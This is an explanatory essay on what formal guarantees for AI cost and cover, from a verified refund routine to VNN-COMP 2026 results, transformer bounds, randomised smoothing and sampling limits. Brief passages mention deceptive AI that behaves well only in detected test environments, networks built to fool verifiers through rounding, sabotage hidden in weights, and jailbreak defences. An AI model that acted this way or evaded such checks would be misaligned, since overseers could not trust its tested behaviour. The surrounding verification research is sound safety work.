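# Formal Guarantees for AI Systems: What They Cost and How Much Risk They Cover

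## What a formal guarantee says and what it rests on

A formal guarantee is a mathematical proof that a system meets a written specification, either with certainty or with a stated probability, as long as stated assumptions hold. Engineers have produced such proofs for decades, mostly for compact pieces of software where a fault would do serious damage, such as compilers and the cores of operating systems. Researchers now want them for artificial intelligence (AI) too, which is harder because much of an AI system's behaviour comes from numbers fixed in training, and because many of the harms people worry about happen outside the computer.

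Producing such proofs is usually called formal verification. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes it as a 100% guarantee given specified assumptions. A few lines of code are enough to show what those assumptions are and where they come from.

### A payout routine and its proof

Suppose a shop lets software issue refunds of up to $500 a day in total. The routine below works in cents. It takes the amount already paid today and the amount of a new request, and returns the amount to pay.

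```
LIMIT = 50000

payout(paid, request):
    if paid + request <= LIMIT:
        return request
    else:
        return 0
```

A specification is a precise written statement of what a system must or must not do. This one has a precondition that `paid` is no larger than `LIMIT` when the routine starts, and a postcondition that `paid` plus the returned amount is no larger than `LIMIT` when the routine ends.

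The routine is correct on paper but not on many computers. If the machine stores each amount in 32 bits, the largest number it can hold is 4,294,967,295, and a larger sum starts again from zero. With $400 already paid, a request for 4,294,930,000 cents brings the stored sum to 2,704 cents. That passes the check, and the shop pays out about $43 million.

Anyone who tries to prove the postcondition will quickly find this problem, because the proof requires that the addition never overflow, and it can. Changing the test to `request <= LIMIT - paid` fixes the problem, and the precondition ensures that the subtraction never drops below zero. If the test succeeds, the new total is at most `paid + (LIMIT - paid)`, which is `LIMIT`. If it fails, the routine pays nothing and the total stays at or below `LIMIT`. These two cases cover every pair of numbers the machine can hold. The new total also satisfies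 the precondition for the next request, so the same argument applies to every request that day.

The same approach applies to production code. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Ho, Fournet and colleagues, 2026) works through a two-line routine, simplified from a cryptographic algorithm, that computes the remainder when its input is divided by 3,329. The precondition is that the input is less than twice 3,329. The proof requires showing that a multiplication does not overflow, a subtraction does not go below zero, and the result is the right remainder.

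The written-out proof is a certificate, meaning something that people or machines can check with less work than it takes to find. Engineers usually write such proofs in a proof assistant, a program such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle. Its small core, the kernel, checks each step against the rules of logic. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains that bugs in the rest of the proof assistant do no harm, because the kernel rejects an invalid proof wherever it came from. For the same reason, nobody needs to trust the proof's author, whether human or AI.

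### The trusted base

The trusted base is everything that must be right for the guarantee to hold but that nobody has proved. For the payout routine, it includes the compiler, the processor and the kernel of the proof assistant. It also includes assumptions about the shop: the caller supplies the true total for `paid`, every refund goes through this routine, and two copies never run at the same time. If two copies did, each could read a total of zero and pay $500.

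The specification belongs on the list too. A routine that always returns 0 meets the one above but would be useless to a shop. If someone had mistyped the precondition as `paid < 0`, it would never hold, because amounts are never negative, and every routine would meet the specification, including the one that loses $43 million. For this reason, *SoK* (2026), a survey of verification for a family of cryptographic proof systems, counts theorem statements as part of the trusted base. The developers of seL4, a small operating-system core with one of the best-known correctness proofs, warn that formal proofs establish "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean".

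seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the system's trusted base, which includes about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code for ARM processors, about 1,200 lines of start-up code, working hardware, and the correct behaviour of any device that writes directly to memory. The compiler was once on the list, but the seL4 team removed it for some processors by using a tool to check the compiler's output.

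Other projects trust different components. Ho and colleagues trust the Rust compiler and two programs that translate Rust code into Lean. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), a proof about the xv6 operating-system kernel, relies on a mathematical model of the processor and on a Python script that copies the compiled program into the proof assistant.

The seL4 developers argue that such a list of assumptions is a strength because it gives people a few specific things to examine instead of thousands of lines of code. That seems right if the list is complete, but they concede that the machine-checked proof does not ensure it is complete about how the kernel's own memory accesses behave. They also expect some assumptions about the physical world to remain permanently, since no proof can rule out a cosmic ray flipping a bit in memory.

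### Proof compared with testing

The shop could have tested its first routine instead. With $400 already paid, 40,000 of the roughly 4.3 billion possible requests trigger the fault, or about one in 107,000. A thousand random tests would miss it about 99 times in 100. A tester who thought to try the largest possible number would find it. Still, passing tests give no assurance about the inputs nobody tried.

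Testing is still a serious alternative to formal proof. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist who worked mainly on formal methods for twelve years, turned to randomised testing because it worked on programs of millions of lines and found bugs that developers fixed. He shares Edsger Dijkstra's reservation that tests can reveal bugs but cannot show that none are left. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out that testing AI has a further difficulty, because a deceptive system might detect features unique to the test environment and behave well only there.

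A verifier is a program that establishes or checks that a system meets a specification. It is sound if everything it reports as proved is true, given its assumptions. It is complete if it can prove every true property; Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, also require it to reach a proof or a counterexample in finite time. An unsound verifier can miss violations, and an incomplete one can raise false alarms. A program that answers "unknown" to every question is sound, because it never reports anything as proved. Most testing is a search for counterexamples that reports "safe" whenever it finds none, and such a search is complete but unsound, as Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) observe in *No Soundness in the Real World*.

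Making a verifier sound often makes it incomplete, so some safe systems fail its check. For example, suppose a verifier tracks only the range of each number. In the repaired routine, `paid` and the returned amount each lie between 0 and 50,000, so the verifier can establish only that their sum lies between 0 and 100,000. It cannot confirm the limit because it does not track how the two numbers depend on each other. This verifier uses a sound over-approximation, which is a model that allows everything the real system can do and possibly more. If the model is safe, the real system is too.

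Soundness also holds only for the object that the mathematics describes. Verifiers for neural networks typically reason about exact real numbers, but computers round. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes to 0 in one common number format and 1 in a more precise one. Szász and colleagues built networks that behave well in exact arithmetic but are designed to misbehave under a particular order or precision of rounding, and these networks misled every verifier the team tested. The payout routine had the same defect, because it was correct for ideal numbers but not for the numbers the computer used.

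### Three strengths

Now suppose the shop replaces the routine with a neural network that reads a customer's message and decides how much to refund. The strongest guarantee would be that, for every message up to some length, the network never pays more than the limit.

A weaker guarantee is probabilistic. The analyst specifies a distribution of messages and proves that, for messages drawn from it, the chance of an excessive payout is at most, say, one in a million. The bound is certain given the distribution. Boetius and colleagues compute such bounds. A language model adds another source of chance because it chooses its words randomly. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) proves upper and lower bounds on the probability that a model's response to a given prompt passes a chosen check, by working through the possible responses starting with the most probable.

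The weakest kind of guarantee is a statistical one based on samples. If 3,000 randomly drawn messages produce no excessive payout, the shop can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, it would need about three million messages with no excessive payout. Such a guarantee specifies both a failure rate and the chance that the sample was misleading. Boetius and colleagues call such methods "probably sound".

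Both the probabilistic and the statistical guarantees depend on future messages resembling the stated or sampled ones. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that has driven a million test miles safely. That record stops being informative if human drivers start to behave more aggressively around such cars. Fraud is a worse problem than such changes in behavior, because a customer who discovers the one message in a million that works will send it every time.

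### Three targets

The guarantees just described concern the network's weights, the trained numbers that determine its output. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard form, again a precondition on inputs and a postcondition on outputs. The oldest benchmark is a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. One property in the benchmark is that the network does not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching.

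Proofs about weights are hard because a learned system has no line-by-line logic. The payout proof followed a program whose programmer could explain each line. Training produces a network from examples, and nobody directs how it computes. The refund network consists of layers of multiplications and additions with simple non-linear steps between them, and it probably contains no comparison with 50,000. Whatever keeps payouts low may be spread over many weights. A verifier therefore has no designer's argument to follow and must work through the arithmetic for whole sets of inputs at once.

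Preconditions are also hard to specify. Cordeiro and colleagues note that the inputs a network will receive in use, such as all the grids of pixels that are photographs of a road, usually have no precise mathematical definition, so analysts commonly settle for small regions around known examples.

The shop could instead leave the network unverified and put the repaired payout routine between it and the bank. The proof covers every possible request, including any the network sends. The routine is then a gatekeeper, a verified component that lets an AI's output take effect only if the output meets the specification. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) apply this idea to PocketFlow, a small software framework through which AI agents act. They treat the AI as a source of arbitrary actions and prove that the framework enforces its policy for all of them, so the model and its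 training are outside the trusted base. They assume that every external effect passes through the verified interface, just as the shop assumes that every refund passes through the routine. The proof does not cover properties of content, such as truthfulness.

But a $300 refund to a thief meets the specification. The shop wants a guarantee about effects on the world, for instance that no money goes to people who never bought anything. `paid` and `request` aren't enough to state that property. Stating it requires a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings.

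Dalrymple and colleagues build their general scheme around this need. A "guaranteed safe" AI system, in their definition, comes with a quantitative guarantee produced by three components:

- The world model takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. Returning a set allows for ignorance. The shop need not predict what a customer will do if the guarantee holds for everything the customer might do.
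- The safety specification gives each pair of policy π (the rule by which the AI chooses actions) and world model *m* a value ψ(π, *m*) between 0 and 1. For the shop this could be the probability that a year passes without a fraudulent refund.
- The verifier computes or bounds that value. The system qualifies if the result falls in a permitted range, such as 0.999 or above.

The definition also requires the world model to include all future effects relevant to the specification, and to over-approximate them where feasible. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can build such a model for an open-ended setting.

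### Price and coverage

A guarantee takes several kinds of work. Someone has to write the specification, which took two sentences for the payout limit and would take far longer for a word like "harm". A person or program has to find the proof, and a machine has to check it, which is usually the easy part. When the shop switches to a separate limit for each customer, the old proof no longer applies and someone has to repair it. A guarantee can also reduce performance, because a verified system may run more slowly or refuse things it could safely have done. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues predicted that developers would spread much of the work over time by reusing specifications and verification methods from one AI system to the next.

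Coverage is the share of the total risk that comes from failures the guarantee rules out. Suppose the shop expects to lose $10,000 a year on refunds, $2,000 from payouts above the limit and $8,000 from small refunds to fraudsters. The proof about the payout routine then covers 20% of the risk, however little work it took, and somewhat less if anything in the trusted base might fail. Nobody has comparable loss figures for AI. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, says only in general terms that formal verification cannot eliminate all risks but can secure substantial portions of vulnerable components. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025) was more reserved about the AI systems themselves, finding that the methods of the time could not give strong assurances about the behaviour of the most advanced ones.

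The first question is how much effort it takes to get a guarantee for a network's weights, the software around it, or its effects on the world, now that AI can write many of the proofs. The second is how much of the risk from AI such guarantees would remove if they were easy to get.

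## The cost of proving properties of a neural network

A proof about the refund network has to come from the arithmetic in its layers. Most verifiers first compute, layer by layer, a range that contains every value each neuron can take. If the output range is too wide to determine whether the property holds, they divide the problem into cases and recompute the ranges for each one.

### Bounds, then cases

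A neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a simple function. In the networks that researchers verify most often, this function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Take a network with one input and two such neurons:

```
f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(-x),   x between -1 and 1
```

Suppose someone wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1. The simplest method, interval bounds, tracks only the range of each number, as did the verifier that could not confirm the payout limit. Both x and −x lie in [−1, 1], so each ReLU lies in [0, 1] and the sum lies in [0, 2]. The property is true, because f(x) is the absolute value of x, but an upper bound of 2 is too loose to prove it. An output of 2 would require x to be 1 and −1 at the same time, which interval bounds do not rule out.

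Splitting on the sign of x fixes the problem. If x lies in [0, 1], then −x is never positive, so the second neuron outputs 0 and the sum lies in [0, 1]. If x lies in [−1, 0], the first neuron outputs 0 and the sum again lies in [0, 1]. The two cases cover every input, so the maximum is 1.

The looseness of interval bounds compounds as networks get deeper. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) replaced a tighter method with interval bounds in parts of some networks with 256 neurons per layer. The output bounds moved by up to about 6 in a four-layer network and by almost 800 in a six-layer one. The wider bounds were still correct, but bounds that wide are almost useless for proving properties of a network.

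The tighter method, CROWN, bounds each neuron with straight lines instead of fixed numbers. If a ReLU's input z can range from l (below zero) to u (above zero), its output lies below the line that joins (l, 0) to (u, u) and above the line λz for any slope λ between 0 and 1. In the example, the two upper lines are (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2. Because these bounds keep x as a variable, the x terms cancel when the lines are added. The sum is 1, so CROWN proves the property without a split.

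Other functions are less kind. Consider this one on the same range:

```
g(x) = ReLU(x) - ReLU(2x - 1)
```

The network's maximum output is 1/2, at x = 1/2. Interval bounds give an upper bound of 1. Bounding each neuron with a straight line gives (x + 1)/2 − λ(2x − 1), and the best slope, λ = 1/4, lowers the bound to 3/4. To get a tighter bound, the verifier has to split the input range at x = 0. For negative x, both neurons output 0. For positive x, the first neuron outputs exactly x, so the bound becomes x − λ(2x − 1), and λ = 1/2 brings it down to the maximum of 1/2.

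Repeated splitting of this kind is called branch and bound. It makes a verifier for ReLU networks complete, meaning that given enough time, the verifier will find either a proof or a counterexample. Each split fixes a neuron as on or off. Once every neuron is fixed, the network is a linear function and easy to check, but n undecided neurons can produce 2ⁿ cases, which is about a million for 20 neurons and about 10¹⁵ for 50.

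A verifier seldom has to check every case. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that a ReLU's output is 0 if its input is never positive, and equals the input if the input is never negative. Only a neuron whose input can take either sign needs splitting, and there are few of these when the region of inputs is small. One split often settles other neurons too, as it did for f, and the verifier can drop a case as soon as its bounds are good enough. Vorobyov and Ilyushin note that the software library behind the leading verifier can bound hundreds of thousands of cases in one pass on a graphics processor (GPU).

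### What the hardness result implies

Branch and bound takes exponential time in the worst case, and probably every other complete method does too. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network can violate a property is NP-complete. A fast method for this problem would therefore give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, which few computer scientists think is possible.

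The proof translates logic puzzles into networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that does the same. A puzzle is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to make all of them true at once. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the neuron ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 if that clause is false and 0 if it is true, so one neuron per clause is enough to check a proposed solution. The network's inputs can also be fractions, which the puzzle does not allow. Two more neurons per variable can reject fractions, for example by computing the function g, which between 0 and 1 is zero only at the two ends. Some input passes both checks exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

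The theorem makes it very unlikely that any complete verifier is fast on every network, but it does not determine how long a particular trained network will take to verify. In 2026, four verifiers solved all 100 of the benchmark's puzzles, some with as many as 100 variables, with a limit of about 100 seconds each. The theorem also does not restrict incomplete methods such as interval bounds, which are fast on any network but often return "unknown".

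How hard a property is to prove depends on the network's weights as well as on what the network computes. ReluSplitter, a program by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, rewrites a network into one that gives the same outputs but has more undecided neurons, which makes the same property harder to prove. Training can make properties easier to prove, but it usually also makes the network somewhat less accurate.

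Proofs can also be harder to check than counterexamples. A counterexample is a single input that anyone can run through the network, but a proof that none exists may consist of a huge number of cases. The competition requires verifiers to provide counterexamples but not proofs, although the organisers want to require proofs eventually. Until then, anyone who relies on an answer of "holds" without a proof has to trust the verifier's code.

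### What verifiers could prove in 2026

VNN-COMP is an annual competition in which research groups run their verifiers on the same problems, using rented hardware of equal cost. Thirteen verifiers took part in 2026, and the best used one GPU with 24 GB of memory. The main track had 3,373 questions, each consisting of a network, a precondition, a postcondition and a time limit, which averaged about 2 minutes 20 seconds. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines optimised straight-line bounds with branch and bound. It settled 3,164 questions (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

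The table shows results for some of the 24 benchmarks in the main track. "Settled" counts proofs and counterexamples together.

| Network | Parameters | Property | Time limit per question | Settled by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | A region around a sentence's paraphrases stays in one class | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Advice is acceptable across a range of flight situations | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
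| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label survives a tiny change to every pixel | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | The label survives small changes to pixels | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| Image generators | 0.5–68 million | The image shows a car at the requested distance | about 17 minutes on average | 20 of 21 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | The label survives changes to one, some or all pixels | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

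Verifiers have improved greatly on the oldest benchmark, the collision-avoidance networks. When researchers first verified these networks, some properties took days and some runs never finished. In 2026, three verifiers settled all 186 questions, and the winner took about two seconds on many of them.

The 94% depends on how the benchmarks were designed and selected, so it does not estimate how often verification would work on a network that someone wants to deploy. Proposers choose the questions and time limits, and entrants vote on which benchmarks count towards the main track. For several image benchmarks, the proposers removed questions that basic CROWN could already answer, which lowers the share. Other proposers kept their questions easy enough for current tools to answer.

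In a broader test that accompanied one of the benchmarks, Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers trained to be verifiable, using 10,000 test images for each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. About 5% of the 60,000 runs timed out, though 14% did for one network. The verifier proved a correct and stable label for between 28% and 66% of images, depending on the network, the dataset and the size of the permitted change.

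The permitted changes are small. For the vision transformers, each colour value may move by one step out of 255. In a benchmark for indoor robots, the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre. Each such proof covers only one picture and small changes to it, so the next picture needs another proof. A proof can cover more when the network has only a few inputs. In one benchmark of control networks with two to six inputs and at most about 4,000 parameters, the properties have to hold over the entire bounded range of states. The winner settled all 12 questions in that benchmark. The payout proof had the same kind of coverage, since it held for every request the machine could represent.

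A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The winner settled every question about a network with 138 million parameters, but only 62% of those about transformers roughly two thousand times smaller. Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, but this is weak evidence of its ability. The designers had removed most of the questions that had counterexamples, so a program that always answered "holds" would probably have scored the same. ACT also gave ten wrong or unsupported answers on other benchmarks.

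AI has already reduced the labour needed to build verifiers. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It settled 3,108 questions in the main track, and the organisers counted none of its answers as wrong. Among older verifiers, NeuralSAT had 94 wrong or unsupported answers and nnenum had 58. Even α,β-CROWN had one, on a benchmark whose designers hide counterexamples in the networks to catch unsound tools. But Vibecheck uses the same kinds of algorithm as its rivals, and the number of cases it must check grows in the same way.

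### Transformers and language models

All of these networks are small next to a frontier language model. Leading American developers generally do not publish the sizes of their models, but Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2, released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, some 7,000 times as many as VGG-16. The competition's vision transformers are the closer comparison, because language models are also transformers. Kimi K2 is about 13 million times larger than those networks, which their designers had cut to two or three layers to make them easier to verify.

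Transformers are hard to verify because of attention, the step in which the model weighs each word, or part of a word, against the others. Attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, then turns the results into weights that add up to 1. A method that bounds each weight separately ignores that constraint. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three weights in the ranges 0.5–0.7, 0.3–0.5 and 0.2–0.4. Taken separately, the first two could both be 0.5, so the verifier cannot prove that the first is larger. But the three lower bounds already add up to 1, so the weights must be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first exceeds the second by 0.2.

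Zhang and colleagues kept track of such relations to carry bounds through all of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. On GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million, the method certified 41% of cases and a search found violations in 9%, leaving about half unresolved. Each sample took about 45 minutes, so a thousand prompts would take about a month.

Two features of this result limit its value as a guarantee. First, the researchers varied the vectors that represent the words by only 3 to 7% of the distance to the nearest other word in their calibration, so the region they covered contains no alternative wording. Second, for the deeper layers, they estimated one of the error terms from samples and multiplied it by a safety factor. They have a provable bound for that term, but it is much looser. Their search found no counterexample in 450 checks, which is good empirical evidence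 but doesn't prove that the estimate holds.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked on GPT-2 one layer at a time because verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model". They also found that replacing one word in a prompt with a synonym changed GPT-2's prediction of the next word 21% of the time. This is a more basic obstacle than scale. If a language model really does respond differently to paraphrases, a better verifier will find counterexamples faster but cannot prove that the model treats paraphrases alike.

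*BlockCert* (2025) covers a whole model, the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama. It replaces the model's blocks with simpler stand-ins and bounds the total error by adding up the blocks' errors, each multiplied by how much the later blocks can amplify it. A Lean proof establishes that this way of combining the errors is correct, but the block errors are measured on sampled inputs, and the limits on amplification are partly assumed. The paper states that it does not claim a guarantee for all inputs to a real language model.

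Verification also takes a lot of memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons needs about 4 GB for its weights before the verifier computes any bounds. In their test, dividing such a network between two GPUs cut the peak memory on each from 26.8 to 13.5 GB. Larger networks could be divided across clusters like those developers already use to train frontier models. But more memory would not tighten loose bounds or reduce the number of cases. Randomised smoothing, which averages a network's answers over noisy copies of an input, scales better, but its guarantee holds only with a stated probability.

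### Shorter proofs from knowing how a network works

Unlike the methods described so far, compact proofs use what the network has learned to do. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues introduced them in 2024 using 151 small transformers, each trained to output the largest of a few numbers.

Suppose the input is four numbers between 0 and 63. Running the network on all of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs proves its accuracy exactly, but the proof is as long as the list of inputs. Now suppose someone has studied the weights and found that the network attends mostly to the largest number and then copies it to the output. A proof can separately check how strongly the larger number in each pair outweighs the smaller and how reliably the network copies each number. There are only 4,096 pairs, so this proof is far shorter.

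The shorter proof gives a weaker bound because it has to allow for the worst attention and the worst copying occurring together, even if no input produces both. The maximum of 2 for f was loose for the same reason. Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of constructing such proofs. Shorter proofs required more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful accounts of the mechanism gave tighter bounds. Their main obstacle was the small, irregular part of the weights that fits no explanation. A proof must assume the worst case for each piece of this remainder, and these worst cases add up.

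Compact proofs are attractive because simpler mechanisms allow shorter proofs, and even a large network might use a simple mechanism for a given task. Later work has kept to narrow tasks. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) extracts the part of a transformer that performs one task and turns explanations of that part into claims that an automated solver can check over a finite set of inputs.

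The approach can work on large models only if people, or AI systems, can find accurate explanations of them. Ladner and Althoff's results are discouraging. They computed bounds on how far the interpretable stand-ins that researchers use to study a language model's internals could differ from the parts of GPT-2 they replace. The bounds grew in the later layers, arguably to the point where the interpretations stop being meaningful. Loose bounds were only part of the cause, since attacks also found larger differences in those layers. Retraining one stand-in with verification in mind cut its bound by about 90%, but only two or three of its 20 most active features provably stayed in the top 20 when the wording changed.

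### Real numbers and computer numbers

The bounds for f and g assumed exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Szász and colleagues built networks that exploit rounding to make verifiers return wrong results. Rounding has also caused problems unintentionally in the competition.

Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the stated constraints by a small tolerance, so one verifier could prove a property, another could refute it, and both answers could count as correct. In 2026 the organisers required inputs to satisfy the precondition exactly, and they ran every counterexample in one fixed version of the software. If the output fell short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the verifier still got its points, but the answer did not count against another verifier that had reported a proof. The reference software also rounds, and Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that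 borderline cases may still come out differently on another implementation.

A verifier can make its proofs account for rounding errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, and by allowing for the different orders in which hardware may add numbers. This widens the bounds and usually slows the verifier. PyRAT, which came third, is sound for floating-point arithmetic when it runs on an ordinary processor, according to its developers. When developers compress a network by storing its weights with fewer digits to save memory, a proof about the original network does not automatically apply to the compressed one.

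Rounding is unlikely to change the answer for an ordinary network and a property that holds by a wide margin. It matters when the margin is small, or when whoever produced the weights had a reason to hide something in them. People who worry about deceptive or sabotaged AI have to take the second case seriously.

### Are weights too hard to reason about?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained Hypothesis, a testing library with about a million users, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that model weights are "completely intractable to reason about". Hatfield-Dodds says that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools to be useful, and that conclusions reached by treating floating-point numbers as real numbers are irrelevant.

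The claim about size holds up well for language models. GPT-2 medium is several times smaller than the few billion parameters that Hatfield-Dodds calls very small, and the results for it concern minute changes to the input and rest partly on sampling. The claim is too strong for trained networks in general, because verifiers have proved useful properties of collision-avoidance and control networks over whole ranges of operating conditions, and narrower properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The point about floating-point numbers is also overstated, since a verifier can account for rounding and many properties hold by a margin much larger than the rounding error.

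Nora Ammann, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, largely agrees that proving properties of a large model's weights is intractable, but thinks this is not central to the proposal. According to Ammann, the guarantees would apply to a formal world model rather than to a large model's weights, and any neural networks in that world model would be small.

That answer works if the large model only proposes something that a verifier can check independently, such as a refund amount, a program or a compact controller. The verifier then doesn't have to analyse the large model, and any network it does have to analyse can be small enough for current tools. The answer works less well if the large model itself chooses every action. The value ψ(π, *m*) that the verifier has to bound depends on the policy π, which in this case is the large model. The verifier must either analyse the model's weights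 or assume that the model might take any action. Making that assumption takes little effort, but any guarantee then depends entirely on the checks on the model's outputs.

Faster verifiers alone would not make proofs about a large model's weights much more useful. The properties in the competition are inequalities between a network's numerical inputs and outputs. People would most like to prove that a frontier model never tries to deceive its users, but nobody knows how to write that as an inequality.

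## Cheaper guarantees that hold only with a stated probability

Testing a network by sampling its outputs requires no analysis of its weights, so it works on any network that can be run, including a trillion-parameter language model. The property being tested can be anything a person or program can recognise in an output, such as a leaked address or insecure code. But the guarantee allows a small rate of failure, and it applies only to inputs drawn from the same distribution as the sampled ones.

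### Three over n

Suppose the refund network pays too much on an unknown fraction p of messages, and the shop tests it on n messages drawn independently from one source. The chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. After a clean run, the shop can reject every p that would have made such a run less than 5% likely. The borderline value is:

```
(1 - p)^n = 0.05
p = 1 - 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n
```

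The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996, so a limit of one in a million takes about three million clean trials.

If n trials produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n at 95% confidence. At 99.9% confidence, it is about 6.9/n, so establishing the same limit takes only 2.3 times as many trials. But each tenfold cut in the limit takes ten times as many trials. If one failure occurs during the run, the 95% limit rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

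Three million trials are practical for a fast network. At one second each, they take 35 days on one machine and under an hour on a thousand. But a system that fails once in a million uses fails about 1,000 times in a billion. A large shop could tolerate 1,000 excessive refunds, but 1,000 working recipes for a nerve agent would be far more serious. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a company that can tolerate one answer a year outside its model's permitted subjects, and so needs a bound of about one in a billion. Sampling would take three billion clean trials to show that. To have a 95% chance of no failure at all in a billion uses, the company would need about 58 billion clean trials.

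### Randomised smoothing

Sampling can also support a guarantee about every input in a small region, including inputs an attacker picks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to do this for image classifiers of any size. Their method makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of each copy, classifies all the copies and returns the most common label. The guarantee applies to this smoothed classifier and not to the original network. Its label stays the same for every picture within a distance R of the original:

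```
R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) - Φ⁻¹(pB))
```

Here pA is the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and pB is the probability of the runner-up. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability to standard deviations on a bell curve, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.977 becomes about 2. Cohen and colleagues cautiously set pB to 1 − pA, which reduces the formula to R = σΦ⁻¹(pA).

The proof bounds the damage an attacker could do by moving the picture a distance d, which moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d. Among all classifiers with the same pA, the one that would lose the most from that move divides the cloud with a flat boundary. Its top label's share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ), which stays above one half as long as d is less than σΦ⁻¹(pA). Because the proof covers this worst case, it requires no information about the weights.

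If σ is 0.25 and 97.7% of a picture's noisy copies get the same label, the picture's radius is 0.5. Within that radius, an attacker could change one pixel by half its range, or each of 1,000 pixels by about 4 steps out of 255.

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a large network, so the method estimates it, which makes the guarantee probabilistic. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of the input to pick the label and 100,000 more to find a lower limit for pA with 99.9% confidence. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the same arithmetic as for the refund network gives a lower limit of about 0.99993, so the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ.

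Certifying one picture from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, took 110 seconds. The smoothed classifier was provably correct within a radius of 0.5 on 49% of pictures. Classifying a picture without a certificate took 0.15 seconds using 100 copies of the picture, but the classifier gave no answer 12% of the time.

By 2025 the certified share was much higher. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) used an image generator to clean each noisy copy before classifying it, and trained the classifier on the generator's worst mistakes. This method certified 74% of ImageNet pictures at radius 0.5 and 64% at radius 1.0, with 10,000 noisy copies per picture. The test covered only 100 pictures, so either figure could be off by about nine points.

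Computing time remains a concern. *RRISE* (2026) puts the original method at more than 1,500 GPU-hours for ImageNet's 50,000 test pictures, and investigates whether a new picture can be certified without running the network many times. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a nearly tenfold speed-up from calculating the effect of the noise on a linear approximation of the network.

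Smoothing is poorly suited to language models because, as *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out, one cannot add a small amount of Gaussian noise to a word. A method called SmoothLLM instead changes random characters in the prompt and combines the model's responses to the altered prompts. Its certificate assumes that a jailbreak, a prompt written to get round a model's safety training, always fails once a certain number of its characters change. According to *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025), this rarely holds, because the success rate of real attacks declines gradually as more characters change. That paper replaces the assumption with a probability estimated from known attacks, which is more realistic but gives no assurance about new kinds of attack.

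### Bounds for language models

BEAVER, the verifier by Wadhwa and colleagues, works through a model's possible responses to a prompt using probabilities that the model itself computes. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each run of the model gives the probability of every possible next token. Suppose the responses BEAVER has found that pass the chosen check have a total probability of 0.70, and those that fail have a total of 0.05. The responses that make up the remaining 0.25 might pass or fail, so the true probability of passing lies between 0.70 and 0.95. These bounds involve no sampling error, and the user can stop the search at any time.

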